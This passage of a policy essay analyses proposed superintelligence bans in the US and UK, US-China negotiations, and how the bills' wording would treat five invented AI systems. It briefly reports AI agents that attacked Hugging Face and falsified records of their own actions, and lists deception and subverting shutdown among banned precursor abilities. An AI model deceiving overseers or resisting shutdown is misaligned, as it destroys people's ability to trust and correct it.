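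In Britain, ControlAI has lobbied legislators one at a time, and by December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers had backed its campaign. The text they supported describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, but its demand to the government is for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is weaker than a ban. Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill that contains ControlAI's proposed prohibition. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, has also published a call for an international treaty, so the same organization is largely behind both the treaty campaign and the British one.

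## Getting rival countries to accept the same restriction

The usual objection to restricting AI in one country is that its rivals will keep developing it. The strength of this objection depends on what a country would gain by reaching superintelligence first, and on whether a treaty would make it give up anything it already has.

### What a country expects to win

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The table scores each outcome for each country from 0, where everyone dies, to 4, where that country wins alone, with the American score first.

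| | If the winner controls the technology | If nobody can control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Only the United States races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Only China races** | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Both race** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the winner controls the technology, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 2, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to competition between AI companies.

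If nobody can control superintelligence, a country gains nothing by racing to build it. But if the country is sure its rival will race, holding back doesn't help either, because its people will die anyway.

A government has to guess which column applies. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that whoever builds a superintelligence will control it. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 4*p* and holding back is worth 3, so racing pays only when *p* is above 75 percent. If the rival races, racing is worth 2*p* and holding back only *p*, so racing pays unless control is impossible. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is the better choice when

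*q* > *p* ÷ (3 × (1 − *p*))

| Estimated chance of control | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 25% | More than 11% |
| 50% | More than 33% |
| 60% | More than 50% |
| 70% | More than 78% |
| 75% or higher | Holding back never pays |

The scores are invented, and a government that greatly feared losing would need more trust than in this example. But a government that sees a 50% chance of superintelligence escaping control can still race to build it because it expects the other side to do the same. Warnings about the danger make an agreement possible, but each side also needs a way to check that the other is complying.

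### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He spoke as if the winner would be in control, but Roll Call reports that he now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. So he may not have been talking about systems that outperform all humans, let alone dismissing the danger of losing control of them.

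His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that worries about controlling AI are "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the same meeting that "we could lose control of the future to AI".

Campaigners for a ban think no country would control a superintelligence, so none can win the race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, comes close to the same conclusion, although he accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. This question is hard for anyone who thinks superintelligence would decide the contest, because the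 power that would make it decisive also makes it harder to control. The problem is less serious for weaker AI, which can give an army an advantage without escaping anyone's control.

Chinese officials talk more about controlling AI than about winning. Foreign minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States should keep AI under human control and discuss rules that apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun wanted the UN to be the main channel for such rules. A commentary in the state outlet China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI"), urged both countries to drop zero-sum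 thinking and criticized barriers to technology and trade.

None of them asked for a ban or a pause. A government can promise human control and still build a superintelligence it believes it can control. China also has an obvious interest in rules that restrain the leading country and in fewer barriers to buying chips, so these statements are only modest evidence that it would accept limits on itself.

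Some Chinese scientists have gone further. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed the 2025 superintelligence statement. In March 2024, he, Yoshua Bengio and other Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. ControlAI's British bill uses a similar test for automated research.

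### What the two presidents agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wu (2026) judged in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

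The American and Chinese governments used different names for the subject of their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council announcing an "AI Dialogue". Drafters of a treaty against superintelligence would have to define the word in the text, or the American version could appear to ban all AI.

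Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his speech, adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

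When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global regulation and Xi called for coordination on safety. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterward that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In 2024, Biden and Xi had made a similar commitment about the use of nuclear weapons.

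The military commitment restricts how armies use AI but does not slow anyone's research, which probably made it easy to accept. The incident channel could matter more in the long run. If both governments reported their failures honestly, they might expect the next system to be harder to control. But a government that thinks it is in a race has good reason to hide such failures.

### How long one country can slow down alone

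Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow down without waiting for China, and leaves coordination with authoritarian governments to the last step of his plan. In his second essay, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Under that condition, democracies can slow down only by about the length of their lead.

Anthropic, Amodei's company, thinks government policy can lengthen that lead. It says democracies have a substantial advantage in computing power. The Decoder describes two scenarios Anthropic lays out for 2028. In one, the United States tightens controls on chip exports and cloud access, cracks down on copying of American models, and ends up 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open and Chinese labs almost catch up.

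Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose China would otherwise advance at the old American pace, but a share *s* of its progress comes from copying and slows in step with American progress. If the American lead is *L* months, the United States can give up

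*L* ÷ (1 − *s*)

months of progress before China draws level. With a six-month lead and no copying, that is six months, which is Amodei's limit. If half of China's progress comes from copying, it is a year. To gain five years, the share would have to be 90 percent.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Activity on that scale suggests that copying is valuable, but the accusation comes from a competitor, and nobody has measured how much of the companies' progress depends on copying.

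The calculation is probably also too optimistic about the early months of a slowdown. A Chinese company that is six months behind can keep copying existing American models until it catches up. After that, it has nothing left to copy and has to do the research itself. An American slowdown would therefore do more to stop China from pulling ahead than from catching up.

Even so, Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, because the slowdown he wants would outlast the American lead. Amodei's language may have made such an agreement harder to reach. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after he called it a "grave danger".

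Export controls create a similar conflict. They lengthen the lead and so allow a longer slowdown, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips as already one of the strains on relations since Shenzhen. A government that expects to need only an extra year might accept that strain, but chip controls can't provide ten years, so a government that expects to need that long should be more careful about damaging the talks.

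### What other governments have proposed

Other governments have been more willing to sign general statements. On September 21, 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls but wanted enforceable rules, including a halt to recursive self-improvement.

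Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

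Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards, and Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to do so. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His office published the plan as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

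| Text | Status | Ban, pause or neither |
|---|---|---|
| **Declaration by 22 countries** | Adopted in September 2026 | Neither; a principle of human control |
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel** | Agreed in September 2026 | Neither; talks and warnings |
| **Paris Call** | Signed in November 2026 | Neither; testing and alerts |
| **Guterres's appeals** | Speeches in September and November 2026 | Neither; slower development and a framework with oversight |
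| **Manchester Compact** | Planned for 2027 | Neither, as proposed |

The principle of human control comes closest of these to a ban, since a government that took it seriously could not build a superintelligence it was unable to control. But someone would have to decide in advance which systems would be uncontrollable. The Sanders and Casar bill is more direct and would require American officials to pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence. The Trump administration is unlikely to seek such agreements voluntarily.

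Smaller countries have another way to exert pressure. Aguirre wants every country to close its market to AI companies that fail basic safety requirements. A company could lose a lot of money if many rich countries did this together. It would have less effect on a state project, or on a company that kept its strongest model for its own research.

### Which restriction rivals could agree on

Two rival countries can agree to a ban on superintelligence more easily than to a pause on frontier AI training. While both are well below the forbidden level, neither has to give up a product, a weapon or its competitive position. They can keep competing over AI that they can control.

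A pause immediately puts either the United States or China at a disadvantage. If both countries stop all progress, China stays behind. If they agree on a ceiling at today's frontier, China can catch up, and the United States loses the lead Trump has promised to keep. The two governments would have to bargain over this before signing, and could, for instance, exchange a ceiling for looser chip controls.

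A ban on superintelligence is easy to sign partly because compliance is hard to check. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed, was also hard to check. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built up an enormous weapons program. By contrast, when the Soviet Union broke an informal moratorium on nuclear tests in 1961, after almost three years, other countries could detect the explosions, so the violation did not stay secret for long.

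Training an AI model is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, so a pause would also need inspections. Once negotiators add limits on computing power to make the ban verifiable, they reopen the argument about who stays ahead. The ban is still an easier place to start, because two governments that doubt they could control a superintelligence can agree not to build one, and then negotiate the limits and inspections that would let each trust the other to comply. Representative Ro Khanna has already called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

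National legislators could act before those talks finish. They could pass a restriction that lasts no longer than their country's estimated lead allows, and extend it only if the rival accepts equivalent limits and inspections.

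## Testing real bills against example systems

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London proposed national bans on superintelligence without waiting for an international agreement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked both bills to growing fear of systems that escape human control. Neither bill is likely to pass soon, but their sponsors had to specify what triggers the ban, when it ends and what the penalties are, so anyone can check how the bills would apply to a particular AI system.

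### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. The bill's permanent ban and temporary pause have different triggers.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of thinking, or that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

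The sponsors probably raised the threshold during September from matching human performance to exceeding it. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Accounts of the introduced text don't mention matching. Stan writes "beats", while Cappelletti and Roll Call both write "exceeds". All three are paraphrasing, and one reporter might have shortened "match or exceed", but it is less likely that all of them did.

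Whether that helps current models depends on which people the law refers to, which none of these accounts specifies. Suppose evaluators test a current model on 100 cognitive tasks and get the results below.

| Compared with | Model does better | Model does equally well | Superintelligence if it must exceed humans at most tasks? | Superintelligence if matching is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **An average adult** | 80 tasks | 10 tasks | Yes, with 80 | Yes, with 90 |
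| **The best human at each task** | 30 tasks | 25 tasks | No, with 30 | Yes, with 55 |

With these invented numbers, the new wording protects this model only if courts compare it with the best humans. If courts compare it with an average adult, the model is a superintelligence under either wording. The 2025 superintelligence statement avoids this problem by specifying "all humans".

The bill's list of precursor characteristics probably matters more for present models than its definition of superintelligence. Reason counted six, including automating or greatly accelerating AI research. Roll Call also lists a system's ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also includes subverting shutdown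 commands.

Roll Call and Reason both report that the bill bans systems with precursor characteristics. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which might lead only to closer inspection, but a ban is the better-supported reading. That would affect current products. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July falsified records of their own actions, which looks a lot like deceiving humans. A model like that would be illegal even if it fell far short of human performance at most tasks.

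### When the American pause would end

The pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan. That is about half the estimated compute for GPT-4, and a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938, the earlier Senate bill on testing. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of full speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in nine and a half months. The pause would therefore affect many companies besides the leaders, although Casar told reporters it would not stop all AI systems.

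The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Neither condition requires anyone to show that advanced AI is safe. An administration friendly to the industry could fill the posts quickly, issue lenient rules and end the pause within months. A hostile or divided Senate could prolong it for years by refusing to confirm the department's leaders. For example, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013.

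Read literally, the bill permanently bans frontier AI as well as temporarily pausing it. The ban on precursors would stay in force after the pause, so developers might gain little when the pause ended. If today's models can greatly accelerate AI research, a bigger model trained after the pause almost certainly could too. Its developer would first have to remove that ability, which would probably weaken the model's programming skills.

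The bill's approval process makes more sense if Congress narrows the precursor list. A company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that the company would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before public deployment. The word "public" leaves a gap, because a company could finish a model and use it for its own research while awaiting final approval, unless the department's rules or the precursor ban prohibited that.

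According to Cappelletti, individuals who break the law could in some cases go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties are proportionate to building a superintelligence, but prosecutors and judges may hesitate to dissolve a large company because its chatbot deceived a tester, and that reluctance would make the penalty a weaker deterrent than a smaller one that courts use regularly.

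The new department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. In their summary, the sponsors also mention export controls and coordination with allies.

The bill had no number when the sponsors released it, and Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. As of early December 2026, it has not become law. Like S. 2938 and Sanders's data center moratorium bill, it will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

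### The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the British bill on September 8. ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Pinsent Masons quotes the definition of superintelligence in Sobel's bill, and it is almost identical to the one in ControlAI's draft, so the rest of the draft is probably a good guide to what he introduced.

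It would be hard to prove in court that a system meets the bill's definition, which is based on its power to get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. But ControlAI's draft lets prosecutors avoid most of that work. It makes reckless disregard of the risk of developing a superintelligence an offense, and it presumes that the risk was substantial if the developer's work materially improved a precursor skill, such as hacking. If the developer also ignored a relevant official precaution, that is enough to show recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

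A prosecutor could win by showing that a model had become meaningfully better at hacking and that the company had skipped a required safeguard for that risk. The prosecutor would not have to prove what the model might eventually become. This is the best idea in either bill, and it works much like the blood-alcohol limit in drink-driving law.

A neighboring clause is too broad because it treats any activity *designed* to improve a precursor skill as facilitating the development of superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A security company might train an AI agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that they can fix the flaws. The training is designed to make the agent better at hacking, so the clause could apply even though the agent isn't close to superintelligence. The company's good intentions wouldn't protect it, because the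 draft says that an intention to produce benefits "of any kind" is no defense. The clients' permission may not help either, because the listed skill is the ability to gain *unauthorized* access, and an agent that can break in with permission can usually do so without it.

The penalties for companies are easier to use than dissolution. A court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, and add a daily fine of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover if the offense continued. For a company with £20 billion in annual turnover, that is up to £2 billion plus up to about £2.7 million a day. The court would also have to confiscate the model's weights, training data and related hardware, and normally order their destruction.

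ControlAI's bill would let a minister order one company to pause a specified activity for up to six months, but it includes no general pause on large training runs. The minister could issue the order if a precursor skill in the company's model "has reached, or is approaching" a level that threatens British security, even if the company had broken no rule. The order would lapse unless the minister reviewed it, confirmed that the danger remained and explained the renewal to Parliament. It would come too late for a sudden jump in capability, but other companies could continue their work in the meantime.

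Inspectors could also test a model without letting its developer watch or keep a copy of the test. That would make it harder for the developer to train its next model to pass.

The ban would have no end date and would apply to the government as well as to companies. But it would cover only work for which a substantial part of the technical, computing, operational or organizational steps takes place in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the bill could cover a model that its British staff train on American chips. It would not cover a model that OpenAI builds entirely in the United States. To compensate, the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year.

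Some of the draft's faults are only cross-referencing errors. Clause 13(9) makes it an offense to ignore the official precautions, but the draft attaches the penalty to clause 13(7), which covers when ministers should review their evidence. A company could argue that its offense has no penalty. The definition of "material autonomy", which determines whether automated research is illegal, refers to itself instead of to the clause about research. Sobel's version may already correct these errors, and a parliamentary committee could fix them easily.

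His bigger problem is the lack of government support. On the day he presented the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to reconsider, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Burnham's later Manchester Compact does not include a ban, and as of early December the bill has not become law.

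### Five systems and five rules

The examples below are invented, but companies could build most of them now or fairly soon.

- **Deployed assistant.** A general model, better than people at many tasks, that was on sale before the rule took effect. It took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- **Tenfold run.** A new general model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Its developer expects a much better assistant, not a superintelligence.
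- **Protein model.** A new system trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that predicts protein shapes and does nothing else.
- **Copied model.** A small new model trained on the deployed assistant's answers. It took only 10²⁴ FLOP of its own but is nearly as good at programming, hacking and AI research.
- **Automated researcher.** A group of AI agents that designs and trains its own successor. No person approves the steps, and each training run takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

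The compute cap in the last column forbids new training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and counts only the operations used to train the model itself. Each cell gives the words or number that determine the result.

| System | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | US bill | British draft | Fixed compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deployed assistant** | No: "training" | No: "essentially all" tasks | Probably: "precursor" | Probably not: "improvement" | No: new runs only |
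| **Tenfold run** | Yes: "more powerful than GPT-4" | Probably not: "superintelligence" | Yes: 10²⁵ operations | Probably: "material improvement" | Yes: above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| **Protein model** | Unclear: "powerful" | No: "essentially all" tasks | Yes: 10²⁵ operations | Probably not: "independently" | Yes: above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| **Copied model** | Unclear: "powerful" | No: "essentially all" tasks | Probably: "precursor" | Unclear: "improvement" | No: below 10²⁶ FLOP |
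| **Automated researcher** | Unclear: "powerful" | Unclear: "development" | Yes: "automate or greatly accelerate" | Yes: "material autonomy" | No: below 10²⁶ FLOP |

The compute cap gives the worst results. It stops the protein model, which is probably the least dangerous of the five, and allows the automated researcher, which is probably the most dangerous. A cap low enough to catch the automated researcher's runs would also stop many more harmless models.

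The US bill covers every example system. That would reassure someone who fears missing a superintelligence, but it means the bill hardly distinguishes between an assistant already on sale and a system that rebuilds itself without supervision. The pause would also delay the protein model until the department opened, and people could die as a result if the model led to new drugs. The precursor ban might then apply to the protein model too, if it could help somebody design a biological weapon.

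The 2025 statement has the opposite problem, because it doesn't clearly cover any of the five systems. Its supporters would expect that for the first four, since none of them is a superintelligence. The automated researcher would be covered if "development" includes a process that might eventually produce one. On Zvi Mowshowitz's reading, that depends on how likely the process is to produce one directly, and the agents' developer would presumably put that chance very low.

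The British draft comes closest to sorting the systems by danger. It would ban the automated researcher but probably allow the protein model, because it cannot use any of the listed skills "independently". The deployed assistant is less certain. Selling it doesn't improve its skills, so the precursor rules mostly don't apply. But if it can hack well enough to get around the intelligence services and seriously damage British security, it might already meet the draft's definition of superintelligence, in which case running it would be a crime.

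### Faults that recur in the wording

Several of these results are unclear because the drafters used comparisons without fully defining them. The 2023 letter restricts systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 without giving a measure of power. The US bill covers systems that exceed human performance, apparently without specifying which humans. ControlAI's draft restricts "improvement" but names no baseline. The copied model's hacking has improved enormously compared with the same small model before it learned from the assistant's answers, but not at all compared with the best model already on the market. Each drafter could fix this in a few words, for instance by naming a test, a group of people or a date.

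A bill's choice of verb matters almost as much. A rule on training does not cover the deployed assistant, and a rule on public release would not cover the automated researcher as long as it stayed inside the company. Drafters often put several such verbs in one sentence with one penalty. Separate rules for each stage would be clearer, because starting a training run, modifying the model, using it for research and selling it create different risks.

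The cap fails to catch the copied model because it counts each run separately. Aguirre's accounting rules would add the assistant's compute, bringing the total to 2.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice the limit. This method works badly for the automated researcher. If each generation uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the combined total does not pass 10²⁶ until the 21st generation, and by then the agents may have made all the progress the law was meant to prevent. Even with careful accounting, a compute cap needs a separate rule on automated research.

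The US bill's precursor list is too broad because it sets no level for any ability. For hacking, a suitable level might be the ability to take over a well-defended network without human help. For AI research, it might be the ability to complete a whole project that improves a frontier model without a person choosing the experiments.

Finally, both bills give a lot of power to officials who may not want to use it. The American pause lasts until a department that has not yet been created is ready. In Britain, the precursor skills have no legal effect until a minister lists them in regulations. ControlAI set no deadline for this, although it gave ministers six months to set up protections for whistleblowers. A government that disliked the law could leave the list empty, and prosecutors would again have to prove superintelligence. The sponsors could prevent this by writing a first list of skills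 into the British statute and a first set of safety rules into the American one, to apply until officials replace them.
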